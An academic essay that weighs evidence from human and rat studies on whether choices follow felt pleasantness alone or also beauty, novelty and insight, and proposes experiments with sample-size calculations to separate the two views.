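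The studies contrast real experiences with artificial ones, so neither choice shows whether people choose by pleasantness alone. Because the experience machine can provide beauty, novelty and the feeling of understanding as well as pleasure, someone who refuses it is not choosing those felt features over pleasantness. She may want real friends or real achievements, as Kauppinen's version of the one-scale view allows. Someone who plugs in might do so for the pleasure or for the beauty. The relevant choice would be between two machines with equally pleasant programmes that differ in beauty.

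### Interesting lives and the pull of curiosity

Some psychologists have looked for cases where people choose experiences they value for reasons besides pleasure. Oishi and Westgate (2022), in *A Psychologically Rich Life*, argue that a good life can be psychologically rich without being especially happy or meaningful. They call a life psychologically rich if it is full of varied, interesting experiences that change a person's perspective. A year abroad might be lonely and uncomfortable but still make someone's life richer in this sense.

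Oishi and colleagues asked people in nine countries whether they would ideally have a happy, a meaningful or a psychologically rich life. About 7 to 17 per cent, depending on the country, chose the rich one. Even one person who knowingly gave up pleasantness for richness would be a counterexample to the one-scale view as an account of what motivates everyone, but the survey doesn't show that anyone did. A person might choose the rich life because she expects to be bored by the happy one, or because she hopes that her adventures will make her wiser. She also doesn't have to give up any pleasures to choose the rich life in a survey, as she would to live it.

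In *Shared Striatal Activity in Decisions to Satisfy Curiosity and Hunger at the Risk of Electric Shocks*, Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020) showed participants magic tricks and let them gamble on learning how the tricks worked. They would see the secret if they won but face an electric shock if they lost. People accepted more gambles when they were more curious, although the secrets were of no apparent use to them. Hungry participants took similar risks for food. In both cases, the striatum was more active when participants accepted a gamble.

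The lack of any use for the secrets makes later benefit an unlikely explanation, but pleasure and relief could still explain the gambles. Suppose that learning the secret is worth 6 units to someone, and that losing, with a shock and no secret, is worth −8. A gamble with a 60 per cent chance of winning is then worth

0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 8 = 3.6 − 3.2 = 0.4,

so she should accept it on grounds of pleasantness alone. If refusing would leave her with a nagging curiosity worth −1, she should accept any gamble with more than a 50 per cent chance of winning. The activity in the striatum doesn't help to decide between these explanations and a direct desire to know, because the region responds to many kinds of reward.

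Hsee and Ruan (2016) come closer to separating curiosity from pleasure in *The Pandora Effect*. In one experiment, people could press buttons that played either the sound of running water or the screech of nails on a blackboard. Those who mostly didn't know which sound a button would play pressed about 39 buttons on average, compared with about 28 for those who mostly did know. They also felt worse afterwards than those who mostly knew. In another experiment, people who first had to predict how they would feel chose to see fewer unpleasant pictures.

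If people had been pursuing the pleasantness they expected, a reminder to think about it should have made little difference. They seem to have acted out of curiosity, without carefully estimating how the sounds or pictures would make them feel. This is evidence against the one-scale view as an account of what motivates people, though they may have hoped, without much thought, that satisfying their curiosity would be pleasant. It is much weaker evidence against the view as an account of what people have reason to choose, since they chose differently once they had thought about their feelings. And they may have wanted the information rather than a feeling of novelty.

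### Sad and frightening films

People also buy tickets for films they know will frighten them or make them cry. One explanation is that they enjoy the relief when the film ends. Andrade and Cohen (2007) tested this in *On the Consumption of Negative Feelings* by asking fans of horror films and people who avoided them to report both positive and negative feelings. The fans felt about as much negative emotion as the others, but they also felt more positive emotion, and their positive and negative feelings rose together during frightening scenes. Relief at the end can't be the whole explanation if people enjoy themselves while they are afraid.

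In *Why We Like to Watch Sad Films*, Hanich, Wagner and colleagues (2014) similarly found that the sadder a film clip made people, the more they tended to enjoy it. Nearly all of this connection depended on how moved they felt. People often welcome being moved, even though it is usually a mixed feeling. A sad film can therefore be pleasant partly because it is sad.

Both findings help the one-scale view by identifying a pleasure that could outweigh the distress, but neither shows that it does, or that viewers would stay at home if it didn't. Asking people how much they "enjoyed" a sad film is also a problem, because some may use the word to mean that they thought the film was good.

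### What people will pay to avoid pain

Cabanac's experiments suggest that a person's trade-offs are orderly within one setting. In *The Price of Pain and the Value of Suffering*, Vlaev, Seymour and colleagues (2009) tested whether trade-offs stay the same across settings. On each trial they gave volunteers 40 or 80 pence and an electric shock, then asked how much of the money the volunteers would pay to avoid more shocks of the same strength. Volunteers offered more when they had 80 pence than when they had 40, and more to avoid a medium shock when the other shocks in the series were mild than when they were severe.

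The second result has at least two possible explanations. A medium shock may feel worse after a series of mild ones. In that case felt utility could still determine the choice, but a rating of a medium shock would be reliable only for someone who had recently felt similar shocks. Alternatively, the shock may feel the same while its price depends on how it ranks among recent shocks. It is the worst when the others are mild and the least bad when they are severe. Walasek and Brown would expect this, since they think people choose by rankings.

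Walasek and Brown count the effect of cash in hand as evidence against a common scale. This effect is harder to attribute to feeling, since an extra 40 pence presumably doesn't make a shock more painful. The extra money might make each penny less valuable, but 40 pence is a tiny part of anyone's wealth. The volunteers seem to have worked out a price from their immediate circumstances, though they could still have had a stable scale for pain itself.

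According to *How much does it hurt?*, an AlphaGalileo press notice, researchers at Lancaster University nevertheless concluded that prices measured pain more reliably than ordinary rating scales. More than 300 volunteers felt mildly painful stimuli and either rated the pain or said how much money they would accept to go through it again. The researchers also compared people who had used a pain-relief cream with people who had used a placebo. Their conclusion doesn't contradict Vlaev and colleagues, because people could name consistent prices for a particular set of pains and still change them when the other pains in the set became milder or more severe.

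## Whether felt value can be known without simulation

The volunteers in the pain experiments had felt each shock before they put a price on it. Someone who hasn't had an experience can try to imagine it or ask a person who has. The argument for skipping simulation holds only if asking is accurate enough to choose by, and psychologists have compared asking directly with imagining.

### Asking a stranger

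Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, sent 33 women students on five-minute speed dates, each with one of eight men. Some of the women read a profile that the man had provided, looked at his photograph and predicted how much they would enjoy meeting him. Others made the prediction knowing only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. Each woman then received the information she had not yet seen, so they all went into their dates knowing the same things. (The paper gives results for 25 women, presumably because the first woman to meet each man only supplied a rating.)

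The women who relied on a stranger's rating made errors about half as large as those of the women who read the men's profiles, according to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*. The women who read profiles enjoyed the dates more than they had predicted, so their errors can't be explained by the men overselling themselves, which would have made the women expect too much.

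In the second experiment, 88 students wrote a story, believing that someone would use it to sort them into one of three personality types. Half of them read descriptions of all three types and predicted how each result would make them feel. The other half made their prediction knowing only how another student had felt after being put in type C, the unflattering one. Every student then received the type C result. Predictions based on the other student's reaction had 63 per cent less error than those based on the descriptions.

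Most participants did not expect this. Three quarters of the speed daters thought the profile was the better basis for predicting the date they had just been on, and 84 per cent thought it would be better for predicting a future date. A separate group of 63 students, who only heard about the second experiment, also expected the descriptions to be more useful.

These results support one premise of the argument for skipping simulation. The women who had only a stranger's rating didn't even know what the man looked like when they made their predictions, so they had almost nothing to imagine. But both experiments used familiar kinds of experience, not the wholly new kinds that Paul has in mind.

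The participants in these experiments also didn't have to choose anything, so the results show that people can learn felt utility from each other, but not that felt utility is all they care about.

### Whose rating to borrow

According to Gilbert and colleagues, whom Bownds (2009) quotes in a blog post on *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, borrowing another person's rating works better than imagining an experience when people differ little from each other and imagine badly, and worse when the opposite is true. They add that there is no way to know which situation is more typical of everyday life.

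A little arithmetic shows how the two kinds of error compare. Suppose women's enjoyment of dates with a certain man varies around an average, with a standard deviation of 10 points on a 100-point scale. If one woman uses another's rating as her prediction, both of them may be unusual, so her typical error (the root mean square) is √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points. With the average of n women's ratings, it is

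10 × √(1 + 1/n),

which comes to about 11 points for five women and never falls below 10. A woman whose imagination is typically wrong by 12 points should therefore trust herself over one stranger, but trust five strangers over herself. If her imagination is typically wrong by only 8 points, no number of strangers will do better, unless she can find some who resemble her.

Gilbert thinks people differ less than they suppose. They share old bodily mechanisms, so nearly everyone prefers warmth to cold and friends to enemies. In Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010), he predicts that if two random people each ranked all possible human experiences from best to worst, their lists would overlap by 99 per cent. Even if he is right, that figure is less helpful than it sounds, because most pairs of experiences on such a list are far apart, like a cup of tea and a broken leg, and easy to choose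 between. People deliberate about options that are close together, where the remaining disagreements are likely to be.

Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog (2017), in *Social learning strategies for matters of taste*, illustrate the difficulty with Sofia, who is choosing between *Batman* and *Fantastic Four*. Her five friends give *Batman* an average of 3.2 out of 5 and *Fantastic Four* an average of 2.6. But Bob, the friend whose ratings most closely match hers, prefers *Fantastic Four*, giving it 2.5 and *Batman* 2. He and Sofia gave three other films exactly the same ratings, which may mean that he shares her taste or may be a coincidence.

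Analytis and colleagues simulated choices like Sofia's using about 14,000 people's ratings of 100 jokes. Someone who had rated only a few jokes did better by following the average rating, because she couldn't reliably tell who shared her sense of humour. With more experience, most people could do better by giving more weight to the ratings of people who seemed similar to them. People with unusual tastes had the most to gain from this, since the average was a poor guide to what they would like. So ratings are least helpful to someone with unusual tastes who is new to the kind of experience in question, and Paul's examples often involve people who can't rule out being in that position.

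*Predicting what we will like* (Eggleston, Wilson and colleagues, 2015) presents evidence that asking a stranger can be just as good as asking a friend, although people commonly believe that a friend's reaction is a better guide.

Walsh and Ayton (2009), in *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings*, object that Gilbert and colleagues forced people to use other people's ratings by withholding all information about the event. In real life, people usually know something about the event and may trust what they imagine over any report. This is a good objection to recommending ratings as everyday advice, particularly since the speed daters had so little faith in them. It matters less for the argument about simulation, which concerns what a chooser could learn from ratings if she were willing to use them.

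### How badly people imagine their feelings

The case for borrowing also depends on how large the errors of imagination are, which psychologists dispute. The best-known error, called the *impact bias*, is the overestimation that reassured Kauppinen about large decisions. *Using emotion to guide decisions* (2023) gives the example of a holiday. People picture the sunset over the beach and forget the sunburn and the wet, sandy clothes. They also fail to foresee how quickly they will get used to things.

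Levine, Lench and colleagues argue in *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012) that researchers have exaggerated the bias by asking people to predict one thing and then measuring another. Three weeks before the 2008 American presidential election, they asked students how happy they would feel if Barack Obama won. Their analysis covers 394 students who clearly favoured Obama or his opponent, John McCain. A few days after the election, they asked half the students how happy they were in general and the other half how happy they were about Obama's victory.

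McCain's supporters were much happier in general than they had predicted, but about as unhappy with the result as they had predicted. Across all the students, predictions correlated 0.30 with general happiness and 0.89 with happiness about the result. The second correlation overstates how well the students predicted their feelings, since anyone could have guessed that Obama's supporters would be more pleased than McCain's. But both correlations come from the same mixture of supporters, so the mixture doesn't explain the difference between them.

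Levine and colleagues also found that most people misunderstand the usual question. They asked 99 other students how happy they would feel "in general" if their candidate won the next election. At least three quarters said afterwards that they thought the question asked how happy they would feel about the election result.

When Levine and colleagues combined 84 earlier studies, people had overestimated how strongly they would feel by an average of 0.55 standard deviations. The overestimate was 0.80 when researchers waited and then asked about feelings in general, but practically zero when they asked immediately afterwards how people felt about the event itself. In *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013), Wilson and Gilbert replied that the analysis left out contrary studies and misclassified others. By their calculation, people still overestimated by 0.50 when asked about the event immediately.

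Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, defended their classification with a new experiment. People who had read a summary of a newspaper article about a child's death predicted how bad they would feel after reading all of it, averaging 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Readers who reported their feelings straight after the full article averaged 4.33. Those who first answered two questions on topics such as how well the article was written averaged 3.41, and those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.93. The predictions were close to what readers reported straight after the article, but much too high for what they reported two minutes later.

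The disagreement matters because felt utility, as Edgeworth defined it, includes those two minutes and all the hours after them. The filmgoer will be paying attention to the famine film for most of the evening, so predicting how she will feel about it gives her most of what she needs. But a new parent spends many hours thinking about something other than being a parent. For decisions like that, people also need to predict how they will feel when they aren't thinking about the event, and they tend to get that wrong.

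Other people's ratings can go wrong in the same way. If someone asks a mother how happy she is about having a child, she will naturally think about the child. Her answer may accurately describe how she feels at that moment but still be a poor guide to how her days feel. A chooser who wants to rely on her felt utility should ask for reports she makes at ordinary moments of her week.

In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) collected reports of this kind from 209 people for a week. Each evening, participants predicted how they would feel the next day, and nine times a day their phones prompted them to say how they felt. On average, they overestimated their good feelings by about 3 points out of 100 and their bad feelings by about 6. Moeck and colleagues call these errors small, but overestimates and underestimates cancel out in the averages,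 so individual predictions may have been much further off.

An error that is the same for every option doesn't change which option looks best. Someone who overestimates how good two evenings will feel by 6 points each can still pick the better one. She needs what Moeck and colleagues call *relative accuracy*: when she predicts a better day than usual, she tends to have one. Their participants had only a little. When someone predicted that tomorrow would be 10 points more pleasant than her usual forecast, her good feelings were only about 2.6 points above their usual level. People did better in a second study, in which 69 participants each morning named the thing they were least looking forward to. If someone expected to feel one point worse about it than usual, on a five-point scale, she felt about half a point worse than usual. People may therefore be better at imagining a particular event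 than a whole day.

Imagining an experience can also change how much someone values it. In *Learning from imagined experiences via an endogenous prediction error* (2025), participants imagined rewarding encounters with some people and less rewarding encounters with others. Afterwards, their liking for the first group had increased relative to their liking for people they hadn't imagined meeting. The filmgoer might warm to the famine film just because she spent a pleasant half-hour imagining it.

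### Stored values and values worked out afresh

Rats can't read each other's ratings, but experiments on rats have shown what goes wrong if an animal remembers only how good something was. A rat that presses a lever for food could simply store a value for pressing. If the stored value is V and the latest reward is worth r, the new value is

V + α(r − V),

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how fast the rat learns. Nothing in V records what the reward was. Researchers call this *model-free* learning. A rat with a *model* also knows what each action leads to, and can work out an action's value when it needs to:

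value of action = Σ p(outcome) × u(outcome, state).

Here p is the chance that the action brings a given outcome, and u is what that outcome is worth to the rat in its present bodily state, such as hunger or thirst.

Psychologists distinguish the two by making an outcome worse after the rat has learned to work for it, a procedure called *devaluation*. *Investigating habits* describes an early version by Adams, who trained rats to press a lever for a reward and then made them averse to the reward by pairing it with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. When the rats returned to the lever, they pressed it less. The lever delivered nothing during this test, so they couldn't learn anything new about the reward by pressing. A rat with only a stored value for pressing would have pressed as much as before. Rats with much more training often do, which is why psychologists think that practice turns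 some actions into habits.

*Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* describes an experiment by Balleine and Dickinson which shows that rats remember which action earns which food. The rats learned two actions, each of which earned a different food. They then ate as much as they liked of one food and chose between the actions with no food on offer. They clearly preferred the action that had earned the other food. If they had stored only a value for each action, say 5 for both, they wouldn't have known which value to reduce after a large meal of one food.

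So rats represent the outcome itself as well as its worth. This need not favour the pluralist, because the rat may use its knowledge of the outcome only to look up how much it will enjoy it. According to *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), people who have eaten their fill of a food rate its pleasantness as zero and are no longer motivated to get it, though they usually still want other foods. Their ratings and their motivation fall together, as the one-scale view predicts. But these experiments do show that an agent can't choose well if it keeps only the score. The filmgoer with an outdated 8 for each evening had the same problem for a different reason.

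### Tasting again

In experiments on what they called *incentive learning*, Dickinson and Balleine found that a change in a rat's bodily state may not affect its trained actions until it has tried the outcome in the new state, even if it remembers which food follows each action.

*The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* describes one of these experiments. Hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for food pellets and the other for a sugar solution. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry. The sugar solution should now have been more attractive, but the rats worked harder for it only if they had already drunk it while thirsty. Changing the rats' hunger had similar results. Rats trained to press for food while hungry didn't immediately press less when they were full, and rats trained while full didn't immediately press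 more when they were hungry.

This also explains a detail of the devaluation experiments. After the reward had become nauseating, Adams's rats pressed less for it only once they had encountered it again. Balleine and Dickinson's rats learned what a food was worth on a full stomach by eating it until they were full. In both cases, the rats had tasted the devalued food before they chose.

In terms of the formula, the thirsty rat knows what the chain brings but has no entry for what sugar solution is worth when thirsty. It fills in that entry by drinking the solution. *On the origin of the reward function* (2025) similarly concludes that animals have to learn in which bodily states an outcome is desirable. *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* examines incentive learning in mice moved from mild to greater hunger, and attributes the updating to the brain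 region in its title.

The need to taste again shows that a stored value can become outdated. The sip may only correct that value, as a new reading of pleasantness would for bread after a large meal. A pluralist might take these results as evidence that an animal needs the experience itself and not just a number, but they don't show that a second kind of value exists.

It also doesn't follow that every chooser has to go through this. A rat can't find out from other rats how sugar solution tastes to the thirsty, but a person who has only drunk something when she wasn't thirsty could ask someone who has drunk it after a long run.

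### Needing salt for the first time

Robinson and Berridge (2013) taught rats that a cue meant disgustingly strong salt, and the cue came to repel them. The experimenters then made the rats need salt for the first time in their lives. The cue became attractive at once, before the rats had tasted the salt again.

The rats' earlier experience of the salt had been entirely bad, so they can't have been relying on a memory of enjoying it. They are also unlikely to have remembered needing salt. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* points out that laboratory animals almost never run short of sodium, because their food contains plenty of it.

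Frederick Toates proposed in the 1980s that how strongly a cue attracts an animal depends on the animal's present state, just as the pleasantness of the reward does. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* explains that food is more pleasant to the hungry, and that even seawater, which is normally nasty, tastes good to an animal that lacks sodium. On Toates's theory, a cue for seawater can attract such an animal before it has discovered by drinking that the water now tastes good.

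A simple calculation shows how that could work. Suppose a rat does best with 10 units of sodium in its body, its need is the distance from 10, and the value of a mouthful of salt is the amount by which it reduces that need. One mouthful adds 4 units. A rat that already has 10 ends up with 14, so its need rises from 0 to 4 and the mouthful is worth −4. A rat with only 3 ends up with 7, so its need falls from 7 to 3 and the same mouthful is worth +4. Strengthening the old value wouldn't be enough, since −4 multiplied by any positive number is still negative. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) develops a much fuller model around a similar measure of bodily need.

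For the calculation to help, the rat has to know that the cue means salt. If it remembered only that the cue led to something worth −4, it would have no reason to treat the cue differently from one for an equally disgusting bitter taste. So this experiment is also evidence against storing only a score. But it shows that an animal can revise a value correctly without having the experience again, as long as it knows what the outcome is and its body registers the need.

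The salt experiment and the thirst experiment may concern different kinds of behaviour. Robinson and Berridge measured rats' reaction to a cue, whereas Dickinson and Balleine's rats had to work for an outcome. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* holds that bodily needs directly affect reactions to cues but not trained actions. That would reconcile the two results, although salt seems to be an exception even among trained actions. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* cites evidence that rats short of sodium work harder for salt even if they have never been short of it before. Rats may have evolved a special readiness to seek salt, since an animal that had to discover its need by accident might not live long enough. A person can't learn in advance from a bodily shortage of this kind what durian or parenthood will be worth to her.

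The rats' attraction to the cue is also evidence about wanting rather than feeling. Robinson and Berridge's rats approached a cue that had only ever been followed by a disgusting taste. They may have expected to enjoy the salt this time, or the cue may have attracted them without any expectation of pleasure. In the second case, a value signal changed before the rats had any estimate of felt utility to base it on.

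## Tests that would separate the two views

Rats can't report how pleasant they expect salt to be, but people can rate pleasantness as well as choose. Existing studies of human choice are still consistent with both views, because hardly any compare options of equal felt utility. Four experiments could come closer to separating the views by testing the one-scale view as an account of what moves people. Each run tests only one felt feature, so if beauty made no difference, novelty or insight still might.

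### Four designs

In the *matched-pleasantness test*, people try several experiences and rate how pleasant each one feels. They then choose between two that they rated equally pleasant but that differ in beauty, novelty or insight. For example, they might watch and rate several short films, then choose which of two to watch again.

The *number-only test* bears most directly on simulation. Each participant gets an accurate forecast of how pleasant she will find two unfamiliar films, then chooses between them. One group gets only the forecasts, a second group also reads descriptions, and a third also watches a minute of each film. Suppose the forecast pleasantness is 5 for film X and 6 for film Y, but X is far more beautiful. People who have only the numbers should choose Y. If the descriptions lead many people to choose X, and they are later glad they did, the numbers left out something they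 care about.

Researchers could test whether people endorse their choices by adapting a question from *What to Do on Spring Break?* (Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues, 2003). Some weeks after a holiday, students said whether they would take the same holiday again, knowing what they now knew. If participants choose between films instead, they may defend a film just because they chose it, so researchers should show some of them, picked at random, the film they turned down.

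A description can also change how pleasant someone expects a film to be, especially if she trusts it more than the number. Participants should therefore say how pleasant they expect each film to be before they choose. A switch from Y to X counts against the one-scale view only if the participant still expects Y to be more pleasant. If descriptions change choices and samples add nothing, a pluralist can read reviews instead of simulating the experience, but if only samples make a difference, she needs something closer to the experience.

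In the *changed-circumstances test*, people rate how pleasant each film is and choose one, then do both again after their mood or goal changes. They have to repeat the ratings because a change in pleasantness could explain a change in choice. If the ratings stay the same but the choices shift towards the beautiful film, something other than pleasantness has changed. *Productivity Orientation and the Consumption of Collectable Experiences* (Keinan and Kivetz, 2011) reports one way to change a goal. People became keener on unusual experiences after prompts that made productivity more important to them.

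The *compensation test* measures how much pleasantness people will give up for a feature such as beauty. The researchers start with two equally pleasant films, one more beautiful than the other. They make the plainer film more pleasant in small steps, with a better chair or a snack, until the participant switches to it. If she still picks the beautiful film when the plainer one is 1 unit more pleasant, but switches at 1.5 units, the extra beauty is worth between 1 and 1.5 units to her. Repeating this with other pairs shows whether she trades beauty for pleasantness at a stable rate. The test also identifies people who use beauty only to break ties, because they switch at the first step.

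| Test | If the one-scale view is true | If beauty counts in its own right |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pleasantness | People choose the more beautiful of two equally pleasant films about half the time. | They choose it more than half the time. |
| Number only | Descriptions and samples change choices and later endorsement only by changing the pleasantness people expect or get. | They change choices even when expected pleasantness stays the same, and people endorse the better-informed choices more. |
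| Changed circumstances | New ratings of pleasantness predict the new choices. | Choices can shift while ratings of pleasantness stay the same. |
| Compensation | People give up no pleasantness for beauty. | They give up some, at a rate that may or may not be stable. |

### The matched-pleasantness test in full

Each participant watches perhaps twenty ten-minute films over several sessions. During each film, she reports at intervals how pleasant her experience is, and she rates the film's beauty on a separate day. The researchers then find two films that she rated the same for pleasantness but differently for beauty, and she chooses one to watch again immediately.

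Finding such pairs will take some effort. *Beauty, the feeling* (Brielmann, Nuzzo and Pelli, 2021) reports ten experiments with 851 people, in which intense pleasure was one of the strongest marks of the experiences people rated most beautiful. Researchers running the test may therefore have to use moderately beautiful films, or films whose beauty comes with some distress, like the one about the famine.

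The number of choices they need depends on the size of the preference they want to detect. Suppose they want to distinguish a 60 per cent preference for the beautiful film from an even split. They accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if the split is really even, and they want an 80 per cent chance (the *power* of the test) of detecting the preference if it exists. *artbin*, a paper on software for planning clinical trials, gives a general formula:

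N = ((z₁σ₀ + z₂σ₁) / d)²

Here d is the difference to detect, which is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. The σ terms are the standard deviations of a single choice, scored 1 for the beautiful film and 0 for the other. With an even split, σ₀ = √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, and with a 60 per cent preference, σ₁ = √(0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.49. The z terms come from the normal distribution. According to *Statistical primer*, a guide to such calculations, they are 1.960 for a two-sided 5 per cent risk and 0.842 for 80 per cent power. So

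N = ((1.960 × 0.5 + 0.842 × 0.49) / 0.1)² ≈ (1.393 / 0.1)² ≈ 194.

With 194 choices, the researchers can reject an even split if about 57 per cent or more favour the beautiful film. To detect a preference of 55 per cent instead of 60, they would need about 783 choices.

The formula assumes the choices are independent, so the simplest plan is for 194 people to choose once each. But an even split across 194 people could hide two groups, one that seeks beauty and another that avoids it. Instead, one person could make all 194 choices, perhaps between short pieces of music, though her later choices should not depend on her earlier ones. A clear preference would show that something besides her ratings of pleasantness influences her choices, whatever other people do.

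### Errors in the matching

Two films with the same rating may not be equally pleasant. Psychologists ran into this problem when studying whether choosing something makes people like it more. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, describe the usual procedure. People rate some items, choose between two that they rated equally, and then rate the items again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected item's rating tends to fall. Many psychologists took this as evidence that choosing changes preferences.

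But ratings contain random error, so a person may have liked one of the two items more all along. She tends to choose that item, and its second rating tends to be higher because the first was too low. Izuma and Murayama simulated people whose preferences never changed, and the ratings of the chosen and rejected items still moved apart.

The same kind of error could make it look as if people choose beauty for its own sake. Suppose that beautiful films have an average pleasantness of 7 and plain films 5, and that half of the variation in ratings within each group is error. A participant rates one film of each kind 6. The best estimate of each film's true pleasantness is halfway between its rating and the average for its kind, which is 6.5 for the beautiful film and 5.5 for the plain one. Someone who cared only about pleasantness would therefore tend to choose the beautiful film.

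Recruiting more participants would make this worse. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) explain why in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*. In their example, ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools both rise on hot days. They ran 10,000 simulations of 120 days each, adjusting for how hot people said it felt instead of the real temperature. Ice cream sales still seemed to predict deaths in 92 per cent of the simulations. The adjustment removes only part of the effect of heat, and a larger sample makes it easier to detect the part that remains.

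Benjamin and colleagues' survey has the same weakness, because it measured predicted happiness with a single rating. Some of the apparent effect of a sense of purpose on students' choices may come from happiness that the rating didn't capture.

Researchers can reduce the problem by matching films on the best estimates instead of the raw ratings. In the example, a beautiful film with a rating of 5 and a plain film with a rating of 7 both have a best estimate of 6. The participants should also rate every film a second time before they choose. *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory* describes an experiment in which Chen and Risen used this order, and the ratings of the two items moved apart just as much as when people chose after the first rating and before the second. In the matched-pleasantness test, if the second ratings of the beautiful and plain films differed on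 average, the films would be badly matched.

Matching error can also strengthen the pluralist's case. Suppose the beautiful films are sad ones that average 5, and the plain films are comedies that average 7. If one film from each group is rated 6, the best estimates are 5.5 for the sad film and 6.5 for the comedy. Matching error would then make people more likely to choose the comedy, so it couldn't explain a preference for the beautiful film.

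The two films should match both in how pleasant they felt at the time and in how pleasant participants remember them being. Wirtz and colleagues asked 41 students seven times a day during a spring break how they felt, and later asked how they remembered it. The students' memories directly predicted whether they wanted to repeat the holiday, and their reports at the time added nothing to the prediction once their memories were taken into account. So if two films felt equally pleasant but a participant remembers one as more pleasant, she may choose that one for the sake of pleasure.

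### Memories, anticipation and usefulness

A result from Keinan and Kivetz appears to support pluralism. They asked 48 people how they would spend a six-hour stopover in Budapest. About two thirds thought watching DVDs at the airport would be more pleasant, but 77 per cent chose to explore the city in extreme cold. In all five choices in the study, most people thought the unusual option would be more memorable and less pleasant, and in four of the five, most people chose it.

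Keinan and Kivetz's explanation is that people collect experiences for an "experiential CV", which gives them a sense of progress. That sense may be pleasant in itself, and so may the memories. Expecting pleasure can motivate a choice even if the pleasure never comes. *Forgetting to remember our experiences* (2017) reports that people overestimate how much they will look back on what they have done, so a traveller might go into the city for the sake of memories that she will rarely recall. Researchers therefore have reason to ask how much pleasure people expect from remembering, as well as how much they later get.

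The matched-pleasantness test avoids most of this difficulty because the participants have already seen both films, so they have the memories and have learned most of what they could from them. Keinan and Kivetz quote people who thought that New Year's Eve in Times Square was worth doing but that "once is enough". Similarly, someone who only wanted to add a beautiful film to her collection of experiences would have little reason to watch it twice. Showing the chosen film immediately also leaves little time for pleasant anticipation.

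But a film is no longer new to someone who has seen it, and an insight may not surprise her a second time. To test novelty, researchers could let people try two playlists, one that repeats the same songs and one that never repeats a song. After rating several sessions of each, people would choose a playlist for the next session. To test insight, researchers could let people choose between puzzles they solve suddenly and puzzles they solve by routine working.

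The puzzles should teach people nothing useful, or people may choose them for what they learn. Usefulness may explain even some choices of unpleasant things. Oosterwijk (2017), in *Choosing the negative*, found that people preferred images of social scenes involving death, violence or harm over neutral ones. They may have wanted to learn about danger.

### Noise without a second value

If people rated one film as more pleasant but chose another, that would not necessarily show that they value something besides pleasantness. Economists have found similar disagreements between two measures of a single preference. For example, people often choose a safer lottery over a riskier one but put a higher price on the riskier one. Some economists and psychologists concluded that people have no stable preferences between lotteries.

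O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, examine how much of this could be due to random error. In their model, each person has one stable value for an option, but her choices and her stated values both contain errors, which may differ in size. Suppose, for example, that 60 per cent of people find the comedy more pleasant and always rate it higher, but choose so carelessly that they pick it only 55 per cent of the time. The other 40 per cent find the famine film more pleasant, always rate it higher and always choose it. Then 60 per cent of people rate the comedy higher but only 33 per cent choose it, even though everyone cares only about pleasantness.

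O'Donoghue and colleagues also prove a result that bears on the matched-pleasantness test. Suppose people value a lottery ticket at $10 on average, and researchers offer $14 for it. More than half of those who said the ticket was worth exactly $14 to them should take the money, because many of them will have overstated its value, and their true values will tend to lie between $10 and $14. Under the model's assumptions, which include symmetrical errors, an even split occurs only if the offer equals the average value. The two films rated 6 are a similar case.

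Using only the proportions of people who chose each option and who valued it more highly, O'Donoghue and colleagues found that 80 to 90 per cent of experiments were consistent with stable preferences, in two data sets of 323 and 424 experiments. The second data set also linked each person's choices to her own valuations, which allowed a stricter test. That test rejected stable average preferences in about 80 per cent of 84 groups of experiments. But it assumed that preferences and errors follow bell curves, so a rejection might mean only that this assumption is false. The discrepancies also had no consistent direction overall.

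These results are about lotteries, but the theory covers any two options. This suggests collecting many ratings and choices from the same person. If her errors are symmetrical and she has one stable value for each film, then the film she usually rates higher must also be the one she usually chooses. Someone who usually rates the comedy as more pleasant but usually chooses the famine film would be much better evidence for pluralism than a difference between group averages.

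Noise can also bias the compensation test. Shubatt and Yang (2024) argue in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* that when people struggle to compare an option with a list of prices, their valuations drift towards the middle of the list. Suppose researchers ask how much extra pleasantness would make up for a film's lack of beauty, and offer answers from 0 to 4 units. A participant who gives beauty no weight might say 1 instead of 0, because the middle of the list is 2. A list from −4 to 4 would pull her answer towards 0, its midpoint.

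The unit of valuation also matters. In Shubatt and Yang's experiments, the conflict between choices and valuations disappeared at the group level when people valued lotteries in probabilities instead of money. So if the rate at which people trade pleasantness for beauty changes with the method, it may change because the comparison is difficult, not because people care about different things. On Sripada's account, shifts of attention could also change the rate. An unstable rate is therefore weak evidence that pleasantness and beauty are incommensurable. A stable rate above zero would count against the one-scale view, because people would be giving up pleasantness for something else.

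### Fixing the measure of felt utility

Suppose the researchers have dealt with all these problems and 60 per cent of people choose the beautiful film. A one-scale theorist can still say that the beautiful film must have felt better in some way the ratings missed. She may be right, since ratings are imperfect. But if she says this whenever a feature affects a choice, she is counting anything that affects choices as utility, and no result can refute her.

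To prevent this, both sides should agree on a measure of felt utility before anyone sees the choices. They need to settle how to word the question, when to ask it, how to weigh distress against delight, and whether to include pleasure from memories. They should also agree on how large a mismatch between two films they will accept.

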